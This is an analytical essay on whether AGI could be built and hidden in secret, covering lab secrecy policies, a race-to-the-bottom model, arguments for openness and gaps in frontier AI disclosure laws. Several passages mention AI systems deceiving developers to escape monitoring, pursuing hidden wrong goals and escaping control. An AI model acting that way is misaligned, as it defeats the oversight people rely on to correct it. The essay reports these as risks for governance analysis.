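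Greenblatt's argument works only if the people with large clusters know about the idea. An inventor who told nobody could keep it from them, but would have to get through the inefficient early stage on small hardware. Renting a large cluster would shorten that stage, but it would make the project harder to hide because it would leave a billing record and involve a supplier and probably an investor.

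Cheap hardware is also a problem for the inventor, because it helps everyone else too. Byrnes thinks that tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once they knew how. If 10,000 groups were looking for the method, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it in any given year, one group would succeed per year on average, so the first inventor could expect a second about a year later. If AGI is this easy to build, somebody is more likely to build it in secret, but less likely to be the only one for long.

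### How small was DeepSeek?

The Chinese company DeepSeek is a good test of how small a serious newcomer can be. In January 2025, only four months after OpenAI first released its reasoning model o1, DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 on mathematics and coding. Investors were so surprised that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model underlying R1, lists about 200 contributors. They trained it on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with the same peak speed but slower connections between chips. The run took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days, and would have cost $5.6 million at rental prices. The smallest cluster that satellites can reliably find is about five times as large.

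The $5.6 million excludes staff, earlier research and failed experiments, as DeepSeek made clear. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had already bought about 10,000 older Nvidia A100 chips, equivalent to roughly 3,200 H100s. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 newer chips, many of which were weaker models made for the Chinese market. So even this competitor, known for its low costs, had a wealthy owner and probably more than ten times as many chips as its best-known training run used.

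DeepSeek wasn't hiding, either. High-Flyer announced in April 2023 that it was starting an AGI laboratory, and DeepSeek published its methods and started a price war in China in 2024. Most Western investors hadn't been paying attention. If DeepSeek had published nothing, outsiders might have had little idea how good its models were. But it was catching up with a known competitor, so its example shows only that 200 well-funded people could do that.

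### What surveys of AGI projects missed

Researchers at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, have twice tried to list every AGI project in the world. For the first attempt, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), Seth Baum searched the web, technical surveys, and years of AGI journals and conference papers. He found 45 projects in 30 countries, which he called a lower bound.

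Three years later, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) added searches of Crunchbase, a database of startups, and GitHub, where programmers share code. It found 72 active projects in 37 countries. It also found that at least 70 had been active in 2017, so the first survey had missed 25 of them, or 36%.

Most of the 25 were already visible to anyone who looked in the right place. Six were not, because they had started work but had no website until after 2017. Some may have been working privately before a launch, in "stealth mode", while others may just have been slow to make a website. Fitzgerald and colleagues inferred that about six more projects were probably invisible in 2020.

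That estimate counts only projects that eventually became public, so it misses any team that failed quietly or succeeded and said nothing. The survey would also have missed a careful inventor with no website, papers or public code. It excluded secret military programs, as well as ordinary deep learning work unless the developers said they were aiming for AGI.

An inventor who revealed only a little would hardly look more credible. The survey has a long appendix of projects that mentioned AGI but showed little sign of working on it. One company advertised its assistant, LISA, as true AGI. Three others claimed in their Crunchbase profiles to use AGI, but their websites didn't work, and someone had called a checkers program AGI. If a real AGI had been among these projects, the surveyors would have had little reason to pick it out.

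### If many groups could build it

In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Bergal (2020) described another way that individuals or small teams might come to build AGI. She imagined that very many people might become able to build dangerous AGI before anyone could build a safe version. This would be more likely if progress depended mainly on software, if individuals' computing power grew quickly, and if companies were bad at keeping software secret. She had noticed that large organizations made most of the advances, but smaller teams soon reproduced them with far fewer resources.

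Costs have fallen dramatically since then. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, has since produced a model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026), Byrnes suggests how the savings might break down:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

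*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of using models at any given level of performance has also fallen very fast, but that much of the progress in top scores required more expensive models. Byrnes attributes most of the savings in running costs to distilling large models into small ones, but an inventor trying to build the first AGI would have no existing AGI to distill.

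Estimates of how quickly imitators catch up vary widely. The compute needed to reach a given capability has historically fallen about threefold a year, but MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the recent rate at 16-fold to 60-fold. If a company trained the first AGI for $105 million and chip prices stayed constant, the cost would take more than eight years to fall to $10,000 at the historical rate, but only 2.3 to 3.3 years at MIRI's rates. Small groups could then build AGIs in secret, but AGI itself would already be public knowledge unless the first company had hidden it.

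### What would an inventor want?

An inventor who wants credit has good reason to go public early, because someone else may find the same idea. But an inventor can also claim a discovery without revealing it. Galileo circulated some of his as anagrams, and an inventor today could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the code, which would later prove that the code existed on that date, though not that it worked.

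An inventor who wants to make money from AGI could have reason to reveal it or to hide it. Selling the invention means showing it to a buyer, and raising investment means telling people who may talk. But the inventor could also let the AGI write software or trade shares, and keep the profits. Software clients would see only good work and have no particular reason to ask who did it. The wish to keep earning money this way would probably keep a successful project secret longer than any other motive.

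An inventor who fears theft would tell as few people as possible, since a thief could copy a program that fits on a gaming PC onto a small drive. Patents offer little reassurance, because patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months, and the US government can order an inventor to keep an application secret. An inventor who fears government seizure may instead release the code to everyone, so that no government can gain a monopoly by confiscating it.

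Distrust of institutions could lead to the same choice. The inventor of Bitcoin, known only by the pseudonym Satoshi Nakamoto, published the design in 2008 and released the software soon after. An AGI released this way would stop being secret immediately, and nobody could recall it.

An inventor who built AGI might have trouble convincing people even if they wanted to. The Wright brothers flew 24 miles in October 1905, then stopped flying until 1908, partly to protect their design while they looked for buyers. They refused to show the airplane to customers who hadn't signed a contract. In 1906 the Paris edition of the *New York Herald* asked whether they were "fliers or liars". Wilbur Wright settled the question by flying in front of a crowd in France in 1908.

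An AGI is harder to demonstrate than an airplane. An impressive answer on a screen might come from a new invention or from an existing model such as Claude. Examiners could disconnect the machine from the internet and give it problems that no public model can solve, but they would also want to check that nobody had prepared the answers. The best way to check is to inspect the code and run it on their own computer, but that would give them everything they need to copy the system. A fraud would refuse such an inspection, but an honest inventor who is afraid of theft might refuse too.

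## Do people worried about safety have good reason to keep their work secret?

Some people would hide an advance toward AGI even if they didn't want to profit from it, because they fear what others would do with it. They worry that publishing a method would help less careful developers, and that news of progress would make rivals hurry. They also think some findings are dangerous no matter who has them, such as a trick that suddenly made powerful AI cheap to train.

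In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) noted that AI safety researchers disagreed about how open AI research should be. She also thought people were right to fear concentrating the power to create AGI in a few hands.

### What a close race takes away

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if developers published their code and ideas as soon as they could. He thought this would probably speed up AI a little, which he didn't consider very important, but he was more worried that it would narrow the gap between competitors. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them can build a system close to the best.

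A developer with a large lead can pause to work on safety without being overtaken. Bostrom imagines a safety mechanism that takes six months to build and test, and that nobody can finish until the rest of the AI works. A team that is a year ahead can take the six months, but a team that is one month ahead would lose its lead to a team that skipped the work. If the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a team with a large lead can use it without being overtaken.

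Every extra competitor also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. If each has an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three competitors and 88% with twenty.

Bostrom also saw a safety benefit in openness, because outsiders could look for problems. Although they could also help make the AI more powerful, he suspected that they would help more with safety, since developers fool themselves about safety more easily than about ability. An unsafe system may behave well until it matters, whereas everyone can see when a system fails at a task. Outsiders also have less money and pride at stake. This last argument is reversed for an unusually altruistic team, since openness would let in less altruistic people.

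He therefore judged each kind of openness separately. He considered openness about safety techniques clearly good, as long as it didn't reveal too much else, and openness about a project's goals and management generally good. Openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may intensify the race. Openness about code and scientific ideas worried him most, but mainly near the end of the race, since anything published long before then would have spread anyway.

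So a developer could publish freely at first and stop when AGI came close. But Bostrom pointed out that a developer who can stop sharing at any time can't use openness as a credible promise to share the benefits of AGI.

### What three safety groups kept back

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had once considered building AGI itself, acted on these fears in November 2018. MIRI (2018) announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the organization unless somebody decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

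MIRI's staff were looking for concepts clear enough to let people reason about controlling a very capable AI, but they couldn't predict what else those concepts might lead to. Some might resemble interval arithmetic, which uses upper and lower bounds to prevent unnoticed errors but doesn't speed up calculations, and these would be safe to publish. Others might resemble probability theory, which can't recognize a cat in a photograph but was central to the discovery of machine learning. Since it could take years to tell which kind an insight was, MIRI preferred to wait before publishing.

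Several of MIRI's reasons for secrecy had less to do with danger. Its researchers said they held back from ideas they might have to suppress later, and that they thought more freely at closed retreats. Writing for outsiders took time, and MIRI doubted that many of them would get much from half-finished thoughts. But it expected secrecy to make hiring and fundraising harder, reduce useful criticism, and hinder collaboration with the few outsiders working on the same problems.

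MIRI still published the policy, the reasons for it, and a general description of the work, which included a search for an alternative to the standard way of training AI. It also kept the option of sharing results with selected groups. MIRI had announced by the end of 2020 that this research had made less progress than hoped and that it was looking for other plans. In 2024 it turned mainly to policy and public communication, and now argues openly for halting the race to superintelligence.

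Outside criticism is one way to discover that an approach isn't working, and MIRI knowingly gave up some of it, though its research might have failed just as badly in public. Nobody outside MIRI can say whether the unpublished ideas were dangerous.

Conjecture, a London company founded in 2022 to work on AI safety, wrote a more detailed set of rules in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). The rules apply to information that could bring AGI closer, which the staff expected to come across while studying how to make AI safe. Each project is classified as secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, and only certain groups, which may include other safety organizations, may know about a private one. Everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree before anything is published.

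Some of Conjecture's rules are very strict. Staff may not let outsiders know that the company is interested in using an already published technique to train models faster, because its interest might draw attention to the technique. They also may not tell most of their colleagues about secret projects. Conjecture justifies the second rule with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 will is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. At 95% each, it falls to 21%, and at 90%, to 4%. Grimes's formula for leaks uses the same reasoning but assumes that each person is much less likely to leak.

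Conjecture published the policy partly so that others could hold the company to it. Under the policy, staff who are asked directly should admit that they are withholding information and explain why. In Pozen's terms, these are fairly shallow secrets. Conjecture later reported that many other organizations had expressed support but none had publicly committed to anything similar. Another version on its website, *Information Hazard Policy*, lists job titles instead of names for the people who would take over responsibility for the secrets. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether any secrets have leaked, because a leaked idea could look like one that someone else had thought of independently.

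Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has far more money than either group. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. They promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles", as Fortune (2024) reported, and planned to make safe superintelligence their first product. With nothing to sell, SSI has no launch dates to meet, so in theory it can take as long over safety as it needs. But its founders wanted to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

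For two years SSI published no research, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), and for much of that time its website had little more than a mission statement and a way to apply for jobs. But the company was open about its investors and its offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. It had raised $7 billion by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported on its access to advanced hardware.

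Sutskever has since moved away from the original plan. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he said he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually, because people find it hard to imagine powerful systems they haven't seen. In August 2026 an investor said that SSI planned to release its first model that month, but there seem to have been no reports of a launch since.

MIRI, Conjecture and SSI all announced that they existed and that they were keeping secrets. They had little choice, since they needed to attract staff and money. Safety concerns have led groups to keep their methods and results secret, but no safety group is known to have hidden a whole AGI project, though a successfully hidden one would not be known either.

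### A model of rivals who cut corners

Bostrom had earlier helped to put the fear of hurrying rivals into mathematical form. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams that are each trying to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins the race:

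score = c − s

The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' AIs don't matter.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters. When µ is large, the teams tend to be far apart in capability, so a team gains little by skipping precautions.

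Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. They do this for three situations that differ in what the teams know. Suppose there are two teams that hate each other as much as the model allows (n = 2, e = 1), and that µ = 2.

In the first situation, neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduced its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning would rise by half a point. But it would also add one point of risk in the half of cases that it was going to win anyway. It gains nothing, so both teams choose complete safety:

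risk = 1 − µ / (en) = 1 − 2/2 = 0

In the second situation, each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x / (en − e + 1), which is x/2 here. Weak teams take more risk because they would otherwise expect to lose. Averaged over all the possible winners:

risk = (en − e + 1)ⁿ / [(n + 1) × µⁿ] = 2² / (3 × 2²) = 1/3

In the third, everyone knows everyone's capability. The leader's safety now depends only on its lead over the second team, Δ. It chooses Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, because with any higher level the second team would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake:

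risk = (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / [e(n + 1)µⁿ] − µ / [e(n + 1)] + 1 = 1/12 − 2/3 + 1 = 5/12

So the chance of disaster rises from 0% to 33% to 42% as the teams learn more. The last increase comes from learning each other's capability. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.5 and its rival's is 1.2. If the leader knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.75 and runs a 25% risk. If both teams know that the rival is just 0.3 behind, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.3, and the risk rises to 70%. This knowledge helps if the rival is weak. Against a rival at 0.3, the leader would be 1.2 ahead and could choose complete safety. But close races are common enough in this case for the harm to outweigh the benefit.

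The table shows this case and three others. With smaller values of µ, slightly different formulas apply in the second and third situations.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

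A company that keeps its progress secret still knows about its own work, so at best it can move the race from the last column to the one before it. Secrecy reduces the risk a lot in the second row and hardly at all with five teams. In the third row, where the teams are less hostile and skill matters less, it makes a disaster more likely. Armstrong and colleagues accept this, and suggest encouraging teams to share more when hostility is low and skill matters little.

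They thought real teams in 2013 knew almost nothing, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. This describes OpenAI and Anthropic less well, because both have measured their models' progress for years and recently published some of the measurements.

The model also doesn't include ordinary citizens. In the last column, the teams know about each other, but the public may know nothing. If a company hides its progress from voters while rivals hear about it from spies or former employees, the race still belongs in that column.

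Armstrong and colleagues also assume that each team knows exactly how safe its AI is. A team working in secret could easily be wrong about this, because fewer people would check its work. In the first row, secrecy raises the chance of a good outcome from 58% to 67%. If secrecy also caused one in eight otherwise successful projects to fail because of an unnoticed flaw, the chance would fall back to 58%.

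Finally, the teams in the model can't negotiate. Real teams might agree to slow down, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust this requires. The model shows that openness between rivals can be dangerous under plausible conditions, but not whether those conditions hold for the companies now building AI.

### Kokotajlo's argument against secrecy

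Daniel Kokotajlo argues in a 2025 essay for AI Futures Project that hiding an AGI would make it more dangerous. His first reason is that if a company keeps its AGI secret, probably only a few dozen people will be responsible for making sure it is trustworthy and finding out if it isn't.

That matters because an AI with the wrong goals may try to stop its developers from noticing. If it is more capable than they are and has wide access to their computers, one failure of this kind could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Kokotajlo expects at least a few in hurried, largely automated research. He thinks the most likely outcome is a superhuman AI that has the wrong goals while the people in charge believe it has the right ones.

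A rough calculation shows how much outsiders might add. If each of 30 insiders has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw, together they have a 26% chance. If 1,000 outsiders also look, each with only a 0.1% chance, the total rises to 73%. The inputs are invented, and the calculation assumes that people search independently. Colleagues who work together and hold the same theory probably don't, which makes outsiders more valuable.

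According to Kokotajlo, a similarly small group of company leaders and a few officials from the White House and elsewhere in the executive branch would read the checkers' reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that the first test might ignite the atmosphere, then did the calculations and concluded that it was safe. He expects equally serious arguments in an AGI project, with more speculation and fewer calculations.

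Many of the decisions in a secret AGI project wouldn't be purely technical. Its leaders might have to choose whether an AI should obey the company or the government if the two disagreed, or whether to retrain a system at great expense so that people could monitor its thoughts. They would have a financial reason not to retrain it, and nobody outside the project would know that either question had come up.

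Secrecy might still be justified if it kept the technology from a dangerous rival, but Kokotajlo expects Chinese intelligence to find out anyway. Publishing the argument that a system is safe would mostly give China information that it already had or that wouldn't help it develop AGI faster.

The last step is about power, and it applies even if the AI does exactly what its developers want. The same small group would control systems more capable than any human, and nobody else would know enough to object. The group might use the AI to take over the government. Kokotajlo also describes a milder temptation. Leaders who had made reckless decisions might worry about being put on trial if they gave up power, and ask their AI how to avoid a trial.

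Bostrom agreed that openness would usually make it harder for one developer to monopolize AI, but he thought it could help a handful of people seize control if the necessary hardware were already widespread. Groups that work in secret each have to make all the discoveries themselves, which favors large organizations. If everyone shares their ideas and only one insight is missing, a small group has a better chance of supplying it. The problem is serious if AGI will eventually run on a gaming computer, as Steven Byrnes thinks, but smaller if it needs data centers that only a few companies can afford.

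### Why he changed his mind

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he feared a race that somebody would win by neglecting safety or by using AGI to seize power. He now thinks that race is happening anyway, so he doesn't expect hiding milestones to slow anybody down. He thinks a real slowdown would need an international agreement.

He also admits that he oversimplified openness by treating it as a choice between total secrecy and giving everyone the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves, which anyone with enough hardware could run). He had hoped to prevent bad people from seizing power by making sure that good people built AGI first, but he now expects events to be so chaotic that good people would be tempted to abuse their power too.

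Readers of the essay objected that it concentrated on China and neglected competition within the United States. American companies don't spy on each other as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. If one of them published its internal test scores and let employees talk about the latest models, its competitors would learn which lines of research work, and could use the news to raise money. Researchers with access to the models could also help competitors copy them through distillation. The most careful companies may be the best at guarding their methods, so general openness might help more reckless ones catch up.

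One answer is that a rule requiring every company to publish would have a different effect from one company choosing to publish, because each company would learn some of its rivals' secrets while losing some of its own. Such a rule would reduce safety only if American companies spend more on safety when their domestic rivals are further behind, which is possible but far from obvious. People in the industry also hear much of the news already. The public hears it too, but without credible evidence, and can easily dismiss it as hype.

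The objection is still strong against a company that discloses information when its competitors don't, especially about how its models work. It is weaker against publishing what the models can do. Competitors can learn from a test score that something is possible, which helps them, but they still have to find out how to do it. The race model also supports this distinction, because the danger in it comes from learning that a rival is close. If competitors already have a good idea of where they stand, publishing the scores changes their behavior very little and informs everyone else.

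### Telling some people, or telling everyone some things

Kokotajlo proposes specific ways to inform the public about the best systems while protecting their weights. Once a company's systems reached a certain score on agreed tests, the company would post its best internal results. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to every model it still used internally. It would also publish a safety case and let employees criticize it publicly without asking permission.

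He estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the search for problems. He acknowledges that some dangerous people would learn things sooner, though he thinks officials and company leaders tend to exaggerate this harm. Monitoring would not catch every misuse by 10,000 people, but that is far fewer people than the millions who use a public model. Outsiders could argue with the small group, but it would still make the final decisions.

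Bostrom reached a similar position eight years earlier. He favored letting outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise a project's plans and goals, but was much more cautious about sharing code and technical details. The two disagree more about test scores, because Kokotajlo doesn't think revealing capabilities would make rivals race much harder.

Other people would tell governments and expert evaluators but not the public. Bostrom describes their reasoning without endorsing it. Some technocrats fear that a wide public debate would be more heated than useful, and they cite the European dispute over genetically modified food. Supporters of direct democracy reply that the decisions are too important to leave to programmers, executives and officials.

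*AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI initially limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess what it could do. OpenAI had announced the preview, so the public knew about the model before getting access on July 9. This kind of assessment can catch a dangerous ability before release without hiding that the model exists.

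Telling only the government is riskier when the secret is an AGI. Kokotajlo points out that the president would lack the expertise to judge whether the system was safe, and might consult few outside experts because each one could leak. A president who had agreed to keep the secret could also help the company discredit a whistleblower. Independent evaluators are a better check if they can publish their conclusions. If they can speak only to the company and a few officials, they add some expertise to the small group but don't make it answerable to anyone else.

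A developer who is sincerely worried about safety has good reason to protect the weights of a dangerous model, and any method that would make such models much easier to build. The same worry gives it almost no reason to hide that the project exists, who runs it, or how the system failed its safety tests. Such a developer should also want to share its safety techniques, since rivals who use them become less dangerous. Test scores are the hardest case. The developer might delay publishing them briefly if it had a large lead and believed that rivals knew nothing about the lead, but it should still show them to evaluators who are free to raise the alarm.

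The law should determine whether developers have to disclose any of this. A developer can also disclose much of it voluntarily, and what it chooses to share is some evidence of its motives.

### Is it caution or business?

A company that wants to stay ahead of its competitors will keep the same things secret as one that wants to prevent a disaster. The first items on Conjecture's list of dangerous information are code, techniques and theories that speed up AI training, which any ordinary AI company would call trade secrets. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 cited both competition and safety as reasons for leaving out the model's size, hardware and training methods. Readers can't tell whether either reason alone would have been enough.

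SSI is just as hard to judge. One writer at The Information argued that anyone who gave it money should treat it as a philanthropic donation, because the founders had so little interest in revenue. Yet in 2025 investors valued the company at $32 billion, according to 机器之心, although it had no product or revenue. Investors who pay that much presumably expect a return. Fortune (2025) remarked that little was known about the company beyond its stated aim, which would be equally true of a cautious laboratory or a startup in stealth mode.

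Outsiders can therefore infer almost nothing about a developer's motives from the fact that it guards its methods. They can learn more from whether it also hides information that would embarrass it without helping anyone build AI. Conjecture's policy, for example, covers only information about AI capabilities and explicitly excludes information that would merely damage the company's reputation. A company that says it keeps secrets for safety but also hides accidents, failed tests or internal warnings is hiding much more than safety requires.

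A developer's safety concerns are also more credible when it gives something up because of them. A developer who thinks a model is too dangerous to sell should be nervous about using it to build the next one, so delaying internal use is better evidence of caution than withholding the model from customers. The pause that Anthropic's Dario Amodei described in his essay of November 30, 2026 included both measures. Giving safety methods to competitors and accepting evaluators who can publish unfavorable results would be good signs too.

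None of these signs is conclusive. As Gary Marcus's complaint about Claude Mythos suggests, a company can advertise its model's power by describing how dangerous it is. It might publish a frightening test result for that reason, or delay a model that wasn't ready and call this caution. An honest safety group might refuse to publish a failed test because the details would teach people how to misuse the model. A company may also have no single motive, since its researchers, executives and investors can support keeping the same secret for different reasons.

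A laboratory's motives for secrecy can also change. One that stops publishing out of caution may later need revenue, and by then its staff will be used to secrecy and its unpublished methods will be worth a great deal of money. OpenAI has become less open since Bostrom wrote his paper, when he could still describe openness as part of its brand.

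## What must developers reveal by law, and what is proposed?

The main laws on frontier AI are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. None of them requires a developer to announce that it has built AGI. They are mostly about risk, and much of the information they require from developers goes to officials rather than the public.

### The three laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.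 They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they offer a new frontier model to customers.

New York copied much of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law uses the same thresholds but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, and it creates an office that can write further rules.

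The EU sets its main threshold ten times lower. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, and that the Commission can add smaller models to this category. Providers must assess the models' risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice.

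| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Main duties fall on | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers that place a model above 10²⁵ operations on the EU market |
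| Do models used only internally count? | Yes, for risk summaries and incidents | Yes, for risk summaries and incidents | Disputed |
| Who hears about them | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| Routine deadline | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or another schedule the office accepts | Two weeks after the model reaches the threshold, or after it becomes clear that it will |
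| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Under the code, 2 days for major damage to infrastructure and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |

The incident deadlines in the last column come from *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP. Both states also require a warning within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

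The American threshold may already be too high. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models stayed below it, including some that advanced the frontier. If the states would count operations the way Anthropic does, those models are not legally frontier models, and the company does not have to provide summaries about them. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definition.

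### If a company tells nobody

Suppose a large American company with an office in New York finishes a model far stronger than anything it sells. Training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The company uses the model only for its own research and says nothing about it.

In California, the company would already have published a framework that covers internal use. It would also have to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using the model internally. The office must restrict these summaries to staff who need to know, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. According to a September 2025 committee analysis for the California State Assembly, late amendments removed the requirement that companies publish their internal-use assessments.

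A few state officials might therefore learn that the company was using a risky new model. But the law doesn't specify how detailed the summary must be, and doesn't require test scores or the date the company finished the model. The summary might also arrive three months late, which is a long time if AI is speeding up the company's research.

The public would learn nothing about the model, because the company has to publish a report only when it makes a model available to a third party. The company must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it can stay silent. It could probably even deny having a better model, as long as the denial wasn't misleading about risk.

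If the model misbehaved, the company might have to report it. The California Legislature's list of reportable incidents includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. Loss of control is also on the list if it kills or injures someone, so an escape that hurt nobody, like the Hugging Face hack, might not qualify.

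New York will require much the same summaries, and its office may share them with other government bodies. California's law expressly allows the sharing of incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, but doesn't mention the summaries. New York also requires every large frontier developer that develops or operates a frontier model in the state to file a statement of its identity and main owners, and the office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. This rule directly restricts existence secrecy, but it is weak because the penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day plus unpaid fees. The daily penalty adds up to $365,000 a year, and the companies it applies to have revenue above $500 million.

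Other penalties are also small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. At its August revenue rate, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. A company that cared about its reputation might still obey, but the fines alone would not deter one that thought it was about to win the race to superintelligence.

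In Europe, what a developer must reveal depends on whether it has placed the model on the market. The European Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A company could argue that its research model meets neither condition, but regulators could respond that a model that writes a commercial chatbot's code, or trains the chatbot's successor, is essential to that product.

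The AI Act's preamble supports both sides of the debate over whether the Act covers internal systems. It says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, but it also excludes models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* sets out the arguments by article. One argument for coverage is that the Act applies when a system's output is used in the EU. The research and development exemptions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) are arguments against it. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

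If the company planned to sell the model in Europe later, it would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, possibly while training was still under way. If the company never planned to sell the model there, it could argue that it didn't have to notify the Commission. The code of practice doesn't clearly close this gap. Companies that sign it must decide whether the risks are acceptable before continuing development or deployment, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*. But their detailed report to the AI Office is due before they place the model on the market, and CSET describes the code's full risk process as meant for major deployment decisions.

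### Governments, foreign developers and small teams

These laws would reveal almost nothing about a government's AGI project. New York's law applies only to nongovernmental developers. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and its law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A Pentagon contract could therefore forbid a company to send California anything. The EU's Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

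A foreign developer could avoid New York's law by staying out of the state, and the EU's law by not offering its model in the EU. California could hardly enforce its law against a laboratory in China with no American business. A covert project abroad would break an international agreement if one existed, but for now only intelligence work is likely to find such a project.

A small team would fall below the thresholds. With ten H100s, it would need decades to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold and centuries to reach the American one. The EU's lighter duties for ordinary general-purpose models usually start at 10²³ operations, but the inventor Steven Byrnes imagines might train an AGI with less than that and sell nothing.

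The laws have a more realistic gap for rich companies with little revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence in 2025. If such a company trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations while its revenue stayed below $500 million, it would not need to publish a framework or send either state summaries of internal risks. It would have to report serious incidents, but both states penalize only large developers for failing to do so.

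### Whistleblowers

Officials may depend on a company's employees for information if the company itself discloses too little. California forbids frontier developers to silence or punish "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report.

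Employees who qualify have strong protection. Once an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The protection also covers reports of dangers from models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, if the employer has trained or started training a model above that threshold.

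But covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains the secret model, or an outside contractor, would probably not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, but it protects reports of illegal conduct, so it doesn't help much if the company has hidden its model legally.

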